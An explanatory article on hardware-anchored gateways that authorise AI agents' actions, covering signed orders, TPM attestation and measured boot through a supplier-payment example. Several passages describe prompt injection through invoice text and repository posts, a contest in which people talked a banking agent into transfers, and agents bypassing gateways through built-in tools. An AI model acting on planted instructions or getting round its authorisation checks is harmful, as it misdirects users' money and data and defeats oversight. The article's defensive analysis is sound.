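# Hardware roots of trust for authorising software actions: what a hardware-anchored gateway can and cannot guarantee

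## What is a hardware-anchored gateway?

A hardware-anchored gateway is a program that authorises an automated agent's actions and relies on purpose-built hardware for part of its security. The agent is software in which a language model reads documents, works out what to do next and uses tools to request actions, such as paying a bill or publishing a software package. The gateway sits between the agent and the service that would carry out the action. It checks each request against a set of rules, then refuses it or authorises it, usually with a digital signature. The hardware may be a security chip on the motherboard, a chip of the kind used in bank cards, a separate device in a server rack, or a protected region of the main processor. Depending on the type, it holds the signing key, produces evidence of which software the machine loaded, or shields the gateway from other programs on the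 machine.

The usual arrangement today is much weaker. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), an unbuilt design for agent credentials, describes agents that inherit whatever passwords, tokens and key files are on the developer's machine. Any program running under the developer's account can read these credentials, and anyone who has them can use them from anywhere. The paper cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that give agents access to tools, in which 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth, the common standard for delegating limited access.

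### A payment of 4,800 euros

Suppose a company's purchasing agent handles supplier invoices, and the finance manager tells it to pay the bills that arrived this week. The agent opens one, reads the amount (4,800 euros) and the payee's account number, and sends both to the gateway in a request with the invoice reference. The gateway holds the company's payment policy, which allows payments only to accounts on the supplier list and only up to 5,000 euros each. The request meets both conditions, so the gateway uses the company's signing key to sign a payment order and sends the order to the bank. The bank checks the signature against a public key that the company registered earlier, applies its own rules on balances and fraud, and moves the money. The bank is the *relying party*, meaning that it acts on somebody else's authorisation.

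The gateway holds the signing key, and the agent never does. Both the gateway and the bank apply policy. Four parties made decisions about this payment. The manager decided to have the bills paid without looking at this one, the agent took the amount and payee from text an outsider wrote, the gateway determined that the request was within its rules, and the bank, which saw only a signed order, chose to execute it.

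Published designs place these parts differently, which affects security. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) puts the gateway on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach, and that machine carries out the action with credentials it stores. In Ganesan's design, the gateway can run on the same laptop as the agent, as a background program with separate privileges. The person signs a *mandate* in advance, which states which services and actions the agent's credential covers and until when. The relying party then checks each action against the mandate a second time. If the mandate capped payments at 5,000 euros, a bank would reject an order for 48,000 even if it had a valid gateway signature.

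### Hashes, signatures and what lies underneath

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of some data. Anyone can compute it, but nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, gives 256 bits whether the input is one payment order or an entire operating system, and changing 4,800 to 48,000 yields an unrelated result. So does changing the order of the fields, which is awkward, since the payment is still the same. Kodathala and colleagues deal with this by bringing each request *q* into a single standard form before hashing it:

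h = SHA-256(JCS(Canon(q)))

Here, Canon turns the request into a description of its effect, leaving out the agent's explanations. JCS is a published scheme for writing structured data in exactly one way.

A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys. The private key turns the hash of a message into a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. Producing a valid signature without the private key is infeasible. The bank needs only the public key, so a thief who breaks into its records can't use them to forge signatures. A password is less secure in this respect because its owner has to reveal it to use it.

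A signature alone does not stop someone from recording the signed order and sending it again, in which case the supplier would receive 9,600 euros. To prevent this, the bank issues a *nonce*, a fresh random value that it accepts only once, and the gateway includes it in what it signs. Ganesan adds a counter that must rise with every signature. If it doesn't rise, the bank treats the key as cloned and revokes it.

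The *kernel* is the core of the operating system. It allocates memory, controls files and devices, and isolates programs from each other. On an ordinary machine it also sits between the gateway and the security chip, because programs send signature requests to the chip through the kernel.

The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold, and it differs from claim to claim. For "nobody can copy the signing key out of this chip", it is little more than the chip and its internal software. For "the bank receives only orders that fit the company's policy", it includes the gateway program, the libraries it uses, the kernel and the firmware that started the machine. A chip can therefore make the first claim much more reliable while doing little for the second.

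Every such chain of dependence ends at a root of trust, which the US standards agency NIST defines in its *roots of trust* glossary entry as a "starting point that is implicitly trusted." NIST defines a *hardware root of trust*, in the entry of that name, as a combination of hardware and firmware that maintains the integrity of information. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an internet document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues on how machines prove their state to one another, distinguishes trust, a choice someone makes about a system, from trustworthiness, a quality of the system. If a root of trust misbehaves, the machine that depends on it can't detect the fault. The bank can examine the manufacturer's certificates and independent evaluations, but it then has to choose whether to trust the root.

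### Four kinds of hardware

The *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM) is a standardised component in most recent PCs and many servers. It stores keys, accepts a fixed set of commands, and records measurements, which are hashes of software taken before the software runs. Birkholz and colleagues point out that another component has to send these measurements to the TPM.

A *secure element* is a tamper-resistant chip, usually a single microcontroller. GlobalPlatform's *Introduction to Secure Elements* (2018) lists SIM cards, smart cards and chips embedded in phones as forms it can take. Unlike a TPM, a secure element can host small applications together with their keys. One of GlobalPlatform's examples is a digital car key.

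NIST's *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* entry describes a physical device that safeguards and manages keys and does cryptographic processing with them. Companies attach HSMs to servers that produce many signatures. Most callers only send commands to the HSM, but Entrust's *CodeSafe 5 v13.9.3 Developer Guide* describes how customers can write programs that run inside its nShield modules. The module keeps these programs separate from the keys, including the keys they use.

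GlobalPlatform describes a *trusted execution environment* (TEE) as an isolated execution environment in a device's main chip. The processor protects the code and data inside it from the operating system. Some TEEs protect a single program and others a whole virtual machine.

| | What it stores | Runs the gateway's own code? | Reports on other software? | Own display or button? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
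| TPM | Keys, measurements, small items such as counters | No, only a fixed set of commands | Yes, on the measurements it receives | No |
| Secure element | Keys, small applications and their data | Only small applications, rarely a full gateway | Not by itself | Not on the chip; a security key around it may have a button |
| HSM | Keys for one or more servers | Usually not; some models allow it | Not on the server that sends it commands | Some have a front panel for administrators |
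| TEE | The code and data inside it while they run, including keys | Yes | On the code loaded inside it, not on the system outside | Usually not; some phones can give it control of the screen |

The rows overlap. Some TPMs are firmware running in a TEE on the main processor, and cloud providers offer virtual ones that depend on the provider's own software. Product descriptions tend to give the last column too little attention. Entrust's *Working with CodeSafe* has administrators use the module's front panel during set-up, but this does not amount to showing a finance manager the payee and the amount before the key signs.

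Ganesan proposes a scale that spares relying parties the detail. Level 0 means keys in software, and level 1 means a keystore without hardware isolation or a cloud identity alone. Level 2 means keys in dedicated hardware such as a TPM, with ordinary software around it. At level 3, the keys sit in a TEE that also isolates the agent's code, and the hardware measures the program that launches the agent. A bank could then require level 2 for payments without studying each maker's formats. But a single number covers both how hard the key is to copy and how well the surrounding code is protected. A company with an excellent HSM behind a badly maintained server does well on the first but poorly on the second.

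### Four attackers

A *content injector* controls only text that the agent reads. For example, it could use small print in the invoice to instruct the agent to pay a different sum. Ganesan describes a 2025 incident outside payments in which a malicious post in a public code repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents.

A *same-user attacker* runs a program on the agent's machine with the user's own rights, perhaps through a compromised software update. Malicious versions of the build tool Nx did this in 2025 and collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. Such a program cannot copy a key out of a chip, but it may still be able to request a signature from the chip because, as Ganesan notes, most desktop operating systems cannot attest which program made a request.

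The *kernel attacker* controls the operating system of the machine that runs the gateway, through a software flaw or a stolen administrator account. If the gateway runs on the same laptop as the agent, one flaw in that laptop's kernel is enough to gain this control. Running the gateway on a separate machine makes the attack harder, because the attacker then has to break into that machine too.

Finally, a *physical attacker* can open the gateway's machine, tap the wires between its chips or swap its components. The attacker could be a thief, a data-centre technician or the machine's owner.

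The recent agent designs focus on the content injector and on hostile software near the agent. Ganesan excludes kernel attackers on developer machines and physical attacks on the secure hardware, as does *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026). Kodathala and colleagues allow the agent's entire machine to be hostile but assume the gateway's machine is trustworthy. These papers therefore offer little evidence about the attackers a buyer might most want hardware to help against.

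### Three questions about one signature

Claims that hardware "secures" an agent's payments tend to conflate three questions: whether a particular key was used, what software was loaded, and whether a person wanted the action.

A valid signature shows that the company's key signed this order. If the key was created inside a chip that never releases it, the signature also shows that the signing took place in that chip.

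The second needs *attestation*, signed evidence of what a machine has loaded, which a verifier compares with a list of acceptable software. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a bank that refuses to deal with a system not known to be in a good state. The answer is only as reliable as the list. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, acknowledges in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a software hash means something only once it is tied to something real, such as an audit. Even a well-audited program can later do something unwelcome. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung make this point in *AI Identity* (2026), where they write that the credentials cloud platforms issue to running programs authenticate "the container and not the content".

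Neither kind of evidence answers the third question. Sambrook and Sovio observe that once an agent has a valid session with a hardware keystore, any request sent through that session succeeds, whether it reflects the operator's intent or an instruction planted in a document. Kodathala and colleagues similarly distinguish knowing who is making a call and which calls are allowed from knowing whether a human approved the call's exact effect.

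Whether the gateway is intact and whether the company wants a payment are separate questions. Suppose a supplier on the approved list bills the company 4,800 euros for goods that nobody ordered, and hides a sentence in the invoice telling the agent that the manager has already agreed. The request fits the policy, so the gateway signs it with the right key while running the right software, even though nobody at the company wanted the payment. Now suppose an intruder has replaced the gateway's software with a version that checks nothing, and the next invoice happens to be genuine. The manager wants it paid, the signature is valid, and the bank pays the correct supplier the correct amount. Unless the bank also checks which software the gateway has loaded, it has no warning that later invoices will be signed without any checks.

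## What does a signature on an agent's action prove?

A valid signature proves that someone holding the private key signed that exact message. Whether that is enough for a bank to move money depends on what the message contains, what the bank checks, and what the gateway did before it signed. None of this requires special hardware, since an ordinary server with its signing key in a file can produce orders that a bank will accept.

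### The signed order

If the gateway signed only the words "pay 4,800 euros", anyone who intercepted the order could fill in the payee. The signed message therefore has to contain everything the bank will act on. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, list seven items for a request: the agent, the action, the resource it affects, the context (such as the session or risk level), the policy version, a nonce and a time. For the supplier payment, the payee's account can go among the parameters. A simple version without the context looks like this:

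| Field | Value in the example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The company's purchasing agent | One agent's order could pass as another's |
| Action | Create a payment | An attacker could attach the signature to a different operation |
| Parameters | 4,800.00 euros, the supplier's account, the invoice number | An attacker could change the amount or payee |
| Policy version | A hash of the payment policy and its version number | Nobody could tell later which rules the gateway claimed to apply |
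| Nonce | A random value from the bank | The bank could pay the same order twice |
| Expiry | 14:05 today | An attacker could hold the order back and submit it weeks later |

The gateway writes the fields in a standard form and signs the result with its private key *sk*:

m = Encode(agent, action, parameters, policy version, nonce, expiry)

s = Sign(sk, m)

It then sends both *m* and *s* to the bank.

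### The bank's checks

The IETF's *RFC 9421*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force for signing web requests, sets out the verifier's steps in order. It leaves rules on expiry and nonces to each application. For the payment order, the whole procedure could run as follows:

1. The bank finds the signature and confirms that it covers all six fields.
2. It looks up the public key *pk* and confirms that the company registered this key for payment orders.
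3. It confirms that it allows the signature algorithm.
4. It rebuilds *m* from the order it actually received and runs Verify(pk, m, s).
5. It checks that the expiry time has not passed.
6. It checks that the nonce is not on its list of used nonces, and adds it to the list.
7. It applies its own rules on balances and fraud.

If any step fails, the bank rejects the order.

Suppose an attacker between the gateway and the bank changes 4,800 to 48,000. At step 4 the bank rebuilds the message with 48,000 in it, and the old signature no longer matches. The attacker could instead sign the altered order with their own key, and that signature would pass the check at step 4. The order would still fail at step 2, because the company never registered that key.

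Under the IETF standard, a signature covers the body of a web request only through a hash of the body. A bank can easily make the mistake of verifying the signature over the hash without comparing the hash with the body, which lets an attacker rewrite the amount and leave the hash alone. According to the standard, engineers also sometimes switch verification off while debugging. Genuine orders go through whether verification is on or off, so only a test with a bad signature reveals the problem.

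If the attacker copies the genuine order and sends it again, the copy passes the first five steps but fails the sixth, because the bank has already recorded the nonce. Changing the nonce doesn't help, because it is part of *m* and the signature would no longer match. Waiting doesn't help either, provided the bank keeps each nonce until the order expires. The bank's servers need to share one list of nonces, and to check and update it in a single operation. Otherwise two copies that reach two servers at the same moment could both pass.

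### What the bank still doesn't know

Once the order has passed the bank's checks, the bank knows that a holder of the company's key signed this exact payment and that the bank has not already paid this order. That holder could still be an intruder who copied the key file.

The signature also doesn't prove which software was loaded or whether anyone wanted the payment. The order may name a policy version, but with an ordinary signature this is only the signer's claim that the gateway applied that policy. A program that never opened the policy could put the same hash in the field.

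The signature also doesn't prove what happens afterwards. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández distinguish evidence that a request was authorised from evidence that the same request was carried out. Circumstances can also change between signing and execution. If the company removes the supplier from its list at 14:01 and the bank processes the order at 14:04, the bank pays an order that the current policy would not allow. A short expiry leaves less time for such changes but doesn't rule them out.

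A *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it, can replace the assertion about policy with stronger evidence. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández built a prototype in which the agent proves that its plan satisfies the policy in about 352 milliseconds, and the gateway verifies the 805-byte proof in about 309. They argue that an attacker who took over the gateway would defeat the replay protection but could not make a proof valid for a different request or policy. This helps only if someone other than the hijacked gateway, such as the bank, checks the proof again. The prototype also has a single policy built in, and if that policy is badly written, a valid proof can support a bad decision.

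### When the verifier holds the same key

A *message authentication code* is a cheaper alternative to a public-key signature. The sender and the verifier share one secret key *K*, and the sender computes a keyed hash of the message, usually with a method called HMAC:

code = HMAC(K, m)

The verifier repeats the calculation and compares the results. This detects an altered amount just as well as a signature does, and the nonce works the same way. But if the bank and the company later disagree about whether the company ordered 4,800 euros or 48,000, a valid code doesn't prove which of them is right, because either could have computed it. Anyone who breaks into the bank and steals *K* can also issue orders in the company's name, which a stolen public key would not allow.

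Kodathala (2026) accepts this weakness in *aiAuthZ* to gain speed. The gateway makes each decision in at most 0.03 milliseconds, but its records can convince only its operator, not an outside adjudicator who distrusts the operator. This looks like a poor tradeoff for payments. The language model calls in the same tests took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds, so adding a few milliseconds for a public-key signature would barely change the total time.

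### aiAuthZ: codes on the user's messages

aiAuthZ runs the gateway on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials, so an agent under an attacker's influence can neither read the rules nor change them. Each user has a secret key. Every message the user sends to the agent carries a code computed over the user's identity, the session, a hash of the message, a nonce and the time. The gateway first checks that the time is within a 300-second window, then verifies the code, then checks the nonce.

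The code therefore covers the manager's instruction but not the payment. If the finance manager writes "pay the bills that arrived this week", the code proves that the manager sent those words. The agent's later request to pay 4,800 euros only quotes that message's identifier, and the gateway treats the request as made on the manager's behalf. A request to pay a fraudster could quote the same identifier, and the gateway would treat it the same way.

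The gateway uses rules to check the rest: first whether the user's role permits the tool, then whether the arguments are acceptable (for example, whether a recipient is on a list), and finally whether the tool has exceeded its rate limit. By default, it refuses any tool the policy does not mention.

Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios, adapted from a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks probing live agents. Each model faced each scenario five times and failed it if it made even one dangerous request. Anthropic's Fable 5 refused all eight attacks. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused three each, and Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the test, refused four. Qwen3 Max refused one of the four it completed before its provider's rate limits stopped the test. With the gateway in place, no attack succeeded against any model.

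This last result was bound to be zero, because the gateway treated every caller as a non-owner and the policy denied non-owners the tools that the attacks required. Kodathala concedes this and argues that the benefit is getting the same outcome across very uneven models. A comparison on nine cases from the same study is more informative. The full design blocked all nine, while a version that checked the arguments but not the user's identity blocked four. In the other five, someone posed as the owner to use a tool that the real owner may use, and no rule about the arguments could distinguish the impostor from the owner.

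AgentDojo is a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the material an agent reads, and its banking tasks are closer to the supplier payment. Kodathala ran two models on 20 pairs of task and attack, with a gateway that allowed payments only to known payees. The gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attackers, including payments and two password changes. The per-message codes contributed nothing, because the agent followed the planted instructions under the user's authority. Kodathala attributes the blocking to the list of payees, and notes that any gateway with the same list would have blocked the same calls.

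The benchmark recorded no successful attack even without the gateway, so there was little room for improvement. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks the models completed fell from 100% to 80%. A company that regularly takes on new suppliers would soon run into this problem.

### The Open Agent Passport: signed permissions

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) attaches permissions to the agent instead of the user. The agent has a *passport*, a signed credential that lists what it may do and within what limits, such as payments of up to 5,000 dollars each. Before every tool call, the software that runs the agent asks a policy service for a decision. The service checks that the passport is active and includes the requested capability, that rules for this capability exist, and that the agent meets the identity requirements in those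 rules. It then refuses the call if it breaks any of the rules. If the service is unreachable, the call doesn't go ahead.

The service signs a record of each decision with a private key, so an outsider can check the record without being able to forge one. The median decision took 53 milliseconds over 1,000 requests, excluding network time.

Uchibeke's company, APort, tested the design in a public contest where people tried to talk an AI banking agent into transferring money for a $5,000 prize. By March 2026 the service had made 4,437 decisions in 1,151 sessions. At the easiest level, where the policy allowed almost any transfer, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. At the hardest level, which had a restrictive policy, none of the 879 attempts succeeded.

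The contest is good evidence that people can talk a model into requesting a payment it shouldn't make, and that a fixed rule can still block that payment. It is much weaker evidence of how well a usable policy would perform. When the paper compares the two levels, it describes the restrictive policy as having zero capabilities and a limit of 0 dollars, which would block every transfer. Elsewhere, it says the policy allowed transfers to listed recipients within set limits. If the first description is right, zero successful transfers was the only possible result, and a genuine payment of 4,800 euros would have failed too. The contestants also chose their own levels, so the two groups may have differed.

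### Actions that never reach the gateway

In another test, Kodathala connected an external gateway to two agent programs without disabling their built-in tools for running commands, handling files and browsing the web. The models performed the sensitive action through those tools, so the gateway never received a request and no rule or signature could have helped.

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), called the missing property *complete mediation*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They added that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and that designers should be suspicious of saving time by remembering the results of earlier checks.

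Common agent toolkits do not provide complete mediation by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that the default set-ups of LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit leave the authorisation decision to the developer. In its demonstration with a simulated payment service, an unauthorised payout went through when nothing checked the tool call, but adding a check blocked the same call. Commercial gateways can also have limited coverage. According to *guardscope* (2026), Microsoft's Agent 365 applies its policy to registered tool servers, so its coverage depends on which servers are registered.

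The purchasing agent might have a browser with the company's card details saved in it. It could then pay the supplier the 4,800 euros through a web shop, and the payment gateway would have no record of it. Kodathala suggests three remedies. The weakest is a program that scans the agent's configuration for overlapping tools. A stronger one puts the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest keeps all passwords and keys on the gateway, so a tool that bypasses it has no credentials to log in with. *Kairos* (2026) instead places a monitor where data enters and leaves the agent's isolated environment, because a monitor at the tool layer sees only the actions that an agent declares.

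Signed orders have an advantage here over a gateway that only answers yes or no. If the bank carries out only orders that bear the gateway's signature, an agent that bypasses the gateway cannot get its orders carried out. This works only as long as the company's account accepts no other authorisation, including the saved card.

### Why the gateway's host has to be honest

Complete mediation is one of three conditions that security engineers set for a *reference monitor*, a component that checks every access. The monitor must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify, according to *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which credits the conditions to Anderson. The paper describes its own monitor as only partly tamper-proof.

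aiAuthZ and the Open Agent Passport both assume this condition. Kodathala states that a fully compromised gateway host defeats aiAuthZ. That host stores the policy and every user's secret key, so an intruder there could rewrite the rules or forge the manager's messages. The gateway links its log entries with hashes to expose tampering, but an intruder who rewrote the entire log would escape notice unless the operator had stored a recent hash somewhere else.

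Uchibeke assumes that the signing keys are safe and that the software running the agent pauses to request authorisation before each call. The second assumption is demanding because this software often runs on the same machine as the agent's other tools. An attacker who controls the software can skip the request.

Neither design could easily drop these assumptions, because the policy check is an ordinary computation whose result the program then signs or passes on. If an attacker alters the program to skip the check, the output has the same form as before, and the bank has nothing to compare it with. Uchibeke suggests that running the check in a trusted execution environment and attesting to it could reduce the dependence on these assumptions.

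### Rules that nobody wrote

Even a gateway that works correctly and sees every request can enforce only the policy it has. Suppose the supplier sends the same invoice twice and the agent asks for payment both times. The bank issues two nonces, the gateway signs two orders, and each order passes every check. The company pays 9,600 euros. Preventing the second payment would require a rule that checks for repeated invoice numbers, because the nonce only stops someone from reusing an order.

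The 5,000-euro cap has a similar gap. An agent can move 48,000 euros to a listed account by making ten payments of 4,800. Uchibeke acknowledges that version 1.0 of the passport checks each call separately and would miss this. A draft of the next version adds running totals.

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, show how hard it is to write a complete policy. Their agent must send the public parts of a private report to Alice, once. An early policy required the content to carry a "public" label and the address to come from a designated directory. It did not require the content to come from the report, so the agent could send Alice any unrelated public text. The researchers added a rule that the content must come out of the tool that strips private fields. An attacker's text could still get through if the agent ran it through that tool first, and blocking this required another rule.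 The core of their monitor has machine-checked proofs, but these show only that it applies the policy correctly, so it cannot enforce a rule that the policy omits.

A rule can also be wrong. The tests in *Capability Gates* include a payment whose amount is "not a number", a value that computers use for undefined results. Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, any greater-than or less-than comparison with this value is false. A gateway that refuses amounts above 5,000 would therefore let the payment through, while one that accepts only amounts between 0 and 5,000 would refuse it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the second kind of rule in 1975, arguing that mistakes in a list of permissions tend to block something legitimate, which people notice and report.

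A single missing rule can leave a policy open to attack. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) reports a test of 50 attacks in which the agent used a value from a trusted source that the user had not authorised for the task, much like paying the wrong supplier from the approved list. A policy that checked only where values came from let all 50 through. A policy that also compared each value with a statement of what the user wanted let none through. A stricter existing approach also blocked all 50, but it rejected 16 of 50 harmless tasks.

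Such a statement has to exist before the agent acts, and often nobody can write it in enough detail. *Kairos* argues that a monitor which can only allow or refuse will therefore either block some legitimate work or let some attacks through. The finance manager who asked for this week's bills to be paid didn't know which bills had arrived. A list of known payees would block a real bill from a new supplier, but without it a forged invoice for 4,800 euros would also be paid.

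## How does a TPM show which software the gateway booted?

The machine sends the TPM a hash of each program before starting it. The TPM later signs a summary of those hashes for anyone who asks. When an order for 4,800 euros arrives, the bank can use the signed summary to check whether the gateway's machine started with software the company approved.

### Measured boot

The TPM doesn't inspect software itself, so each program in the start-up sequence has to hash the next one before running it. Engineers call this *measured boot*. Asokan and Paverd, in the tutorial *Remote Attestation*, begin the sequence with a root of trust for measurement, the code that runs first and that nothing else has measured. On a typical server, the sequence could run as follows:

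1. The processor runs a small block of start-up code that nobody can change. This code hashes the main firmware, sends the hash to the TPM and starts the firmware.
2. The firmware hashes the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system), sends the hash to the TPM and starts the bootloader.
3. The bootloader does the same with the kernel.
4. The kernel hashes the gateway program, sends the hash to the TPM and starts the gateway.

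Step 4 needs a kernel that measures applications. Without this step, the TPM has evidence about the kernel but not about the gateway. Linux has a feature for measuring applications, derived from a 2004 design by Sailer and colleagues. Rowe (2016), in *Principles of Layered Attestation*, explains that Sailer's group wanted to measure applications because many security failures don't originate in the lowest layers.

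An intruder could install a bootloader that loads a malicious kernel but sends the TPM the hash of the approved one. By then, however, the firmware has already recorded the malicious bootloader's own hash in the TPM. To hide the bootloader, the intruder would have to alter the firmware, but the start-up code records the firmware's hash too. Only a change to the start-up code would go unrecorded, so manufacturers try to make that code impossible to alter.

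### How a PCR adds up the measurements

The TPM keeps the measurements in *Platform Configuration Registers* (PCRs). According to Rowe, a hardware TPM typically has 24 of them. A restart sets each PCR to a known value, usually all zeros. After that, no program can write a value of its choice into the register. It can only *extend* the register with a new measurement:

new PCR = H(old PCR || measurement)

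H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || means joining two values end to end. Real values have 64 hexadecimal digits, but four invented ones are enough to show the procedure. Let the hashes of the firmware, bootloader, kernel and gateway be a1c4, 5e02, 93bf and 2d7a. If all four go into one register, it changes like this:

H(0000 || a1c4) = 7f31 (after the firmware)

H(7f31 || 5e02) = c80d (after the bootloader)

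H(c80d || 93bf) = 14e6 (after the kernel)

H(14e6 || 2d7a) = b952 (after the gateway)

The order matters because each result feeds into the next calculation. If the kernel's hash arrived before the bootloader's, the register would go from 7f31 to H(7f31 || 93bf) = 60aa and then to H(60aa || 5e02) = e417, instead of ending at 14e6. Adding the measurements would give the same total in either order.

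Now suppose that an intruder has replaced the gateway with a version that checks nothing, and that its hash is d6c1. The kernel records this hash before the false gateway runs, so the register holds H(14e6 || d6c1) = 3b98. The false gateway would like it to hold b952. Sending the approved gateway's hash doesn't help, because H(3b98 || 2d7a) is 0c5f. The intruder would need some value *x* for which H(3b98 || x) = b952, and with a real hash function nobody can feasibly find one. A restart would clear the register, but the start-up code would then run again and the record would begin from the firmware. (Some processors can reset a particular PCR without a restart, but only while they launch and measure a new program in isolation.)

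You can't tell from a final value such as b952 which measurements went into it, so the machine also keeps an *event log*, a list of the individual measurements in order. Whoever checks the machine repeats the calculation from the log and compares the result with the TPM's value. The log can be stored on an ordinary disk, because a missing, altered or reordered entry would make the results differ.

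A PCR shows which values the TPM received, but not which program sent them. Rowe describes a machine on which several programs send measurements to a shared register after start-up. Malware has corrupted the virus checker, which then sends all five expected measurements itself. The register ends up with the right value, although none of the measurements took place. Giving each program its own register would prevent this, but TPMs at the time could distinguish only five groups of programs.

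Rowe also proves a more general result, assuming that an honest measurer always recognises a corrupted program. If the deeper parts of a system measure the shallower ones from the bottom up, an attacker can escape notice only by corrupting a program after its measurement or by corrupting something deeper. Measured boot follows this order, so it makes an attack harder but not impossible.

### Measured boot and secure boot

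People often confuse measured boot with *secure boot*, in which each stage checks the next program's signature against a list of trusted publishers and refuses to start the program if the check fails. Measured boot doesn't stop anything from running.

If an intruder installs an altered kernel, secure boot halts the machine. With measured boot alone, the altered kernel starts normally, but its hash is in the record. Secure boot accepts an old kernel with a known flaw if its publisher signed it and no one has revoked it. Measured boot shows which version started, so the bank can refuse to deal with the machine.

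A company can use both secure boot and measured boot. Measured boot gives the bank evidence that secure boot alone does not, but on its own it protects nobody until someone checks the record.

### The quote

To check the record, the bank sends the machine a nonce and asks for a *quote*. The TPM signs a structure that contains the nonce, a list of the selected PCRs and a hash of their values. It also includes a fixed marker that identifies structures made inside a TPM, along with details such as the number of restarts. Leaving out those details, the quote is:

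quote = Sign(AK, marker || nonce || PCR list || H(PCR values))

AK is the private half of an *attestation key*, which never leaves the TPM in usable form.

The nonce stops an intruder from saving a good quote and presenting it after replacing the software. It proves only that the TPM signed the quote after the bank chose the nonce. The measurements may be much older, as Birkholz and colleagues point out. A gateway that started in March can produce a fresh quote in June, but the quote still describes what the machine loaded in March and leaves out any later changes in memory.

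The bank also needs to know that the attestation key belongs to a real TPM, since anyone could create a key pair in software and sign whatever PCR values they liked. Each TPM has an *endorsement key* for this purpose, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for it. For privacy, TPMs normally sign quotes with separate attestation keys. Asokan and Paverd give the example of one machine that identifies itself to one service as Clark Kent and to another as Superman. If the same key signed both quotes, the two services could compare the quotes and discover that both came from the same machine.

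A certificate authority, or the bank itself, can link the two keys as follows:

1. The machine sends the manufacturer's certificate for the endorsement key, together with the public half of the new attestation key.
2. The authority encrypts a random secret so that only the TPM with that endorsement key can recover it. The message also contains the attestation key's name, a hash of its public half and its properties.
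3. The TPM recovers the secret and releases it only if it holds the attestation key with that name.
4. The machine returns the secret, which shows the authority that both keys are in the same TPM. The authority then certifies the attestation key.

One of the properties in that name is whether the key is *restricted*. Without this restriction, an intruder who controlled the kernel could write a false quote with the expected PCR values and have the TPM sign it as ordinary data. A restricted key signs only structures that the TPM created, or outside data that the TPM has hashed and found not to begin with the marker. The TPM therefore won't sign a false quote that begins with the marker. It may sign one without the marker, but the bank's software should then detect that the marker is missing.

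A verification function in the widely used tpm2-tss library accepted any number in place of the marker, according to Mondoo's vulnerability database entry *CVE-2024-29040*. A malicious device could therefore pass off a false state as a real one. Version 4.1.0 fixed the flaw.

### Who checks the quote

*RFC 9334*, an architecture document by Birkholz and colleagues, distinguishes three roles. The *attester*, here the gateway's machine, produces the evidence. The *verifier* checks the evidence and issues a result. The *relying party*, here the bank, decides what to do with that result. One organisation can take on several roles, so a large bank might run its own verifier. If the company that owns the gateway runs the verifier, the bank still largely has to take the company's word.

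The evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the *background-check model*, the gateway sends its quote to the bank, which forwards it to the verifier. In the *passport model*, the gateway first gets a signed result from the verifier and then shows it to the bank, and it can reuse that result for many orders. Reuse means the bank relies on an older check, but it saves the time needed to produce a new quote for each order. *Trust Extension For Commodity Computers* reports that a single quote took between 362 and 756 milliseconds, depending on the TPM.

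A machine with a genuine TPM and approved software may still belong to somebody else. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a business that wants to admit only the laptops it owns, rather than every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The bank similarly needs to recognise the company's own gateway, so when it registers the company's payment key, it should also register the gateway's attestation key.

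### Keeping the reference values up to date

The verifier compares the measurements with *reference values*, the hashes of software it accepts. Asokan and Paverd say that maintaining this list is the main challenge for TPM attestation in practice, because there are so many software packages and they change so often.

Suppose the company allows two versions of the firmware, three of the bootloader, four of the kernel and five of the gateway during a gradual update. If all the measurements go into one PCR, there are 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120 acceptable final values. With the event log, the verifier can check each component separately, using only 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 hashes. But somebody still has to collect those hashes from several suppliers and confirm that they are genuine.

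The verifier's list of accepted hashes must also be kept up to date. If the company installs a new kernel on Tuesday and the verifier receives its hash on Thursday, the bank will reject genuine payments for two days. If a kernel with a known flaw stays on the list, an intruder can reinstall it, break in through the flaw and still have a machine that passes the check. The verifier cannot allow for small differences either, since, as Rowe notes, even a change with no effect on security changes the hash.

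A common format would at least make the lists easier to share. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2024) proposes one in which manufacturers, distributors and device owners can publish reference values. Asokan and Paverd describe another approach, *property-based attestation*, in which a trusted third party translates hashes into properties the relying party cares about. MirrorLink, a system for using phone apps in cars, used this approach to let a car's display check what kind of content a phone was sending and block distracting material while the car was moving. For the bank, the property might be "an approved payment gateway with current security updates". A specialist, rather than the bank, would still have to keep the hashes behind that statement current.

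### What a matching hash means

When every hash matches, the bank can tell that the machine loaded known versions of the firmware, bootloader, kernel and gateway, but not that those versions are free of flaws. If the approved gateway mishandles a payment amount that is "not a number", every correctly measured copy has the same bug.

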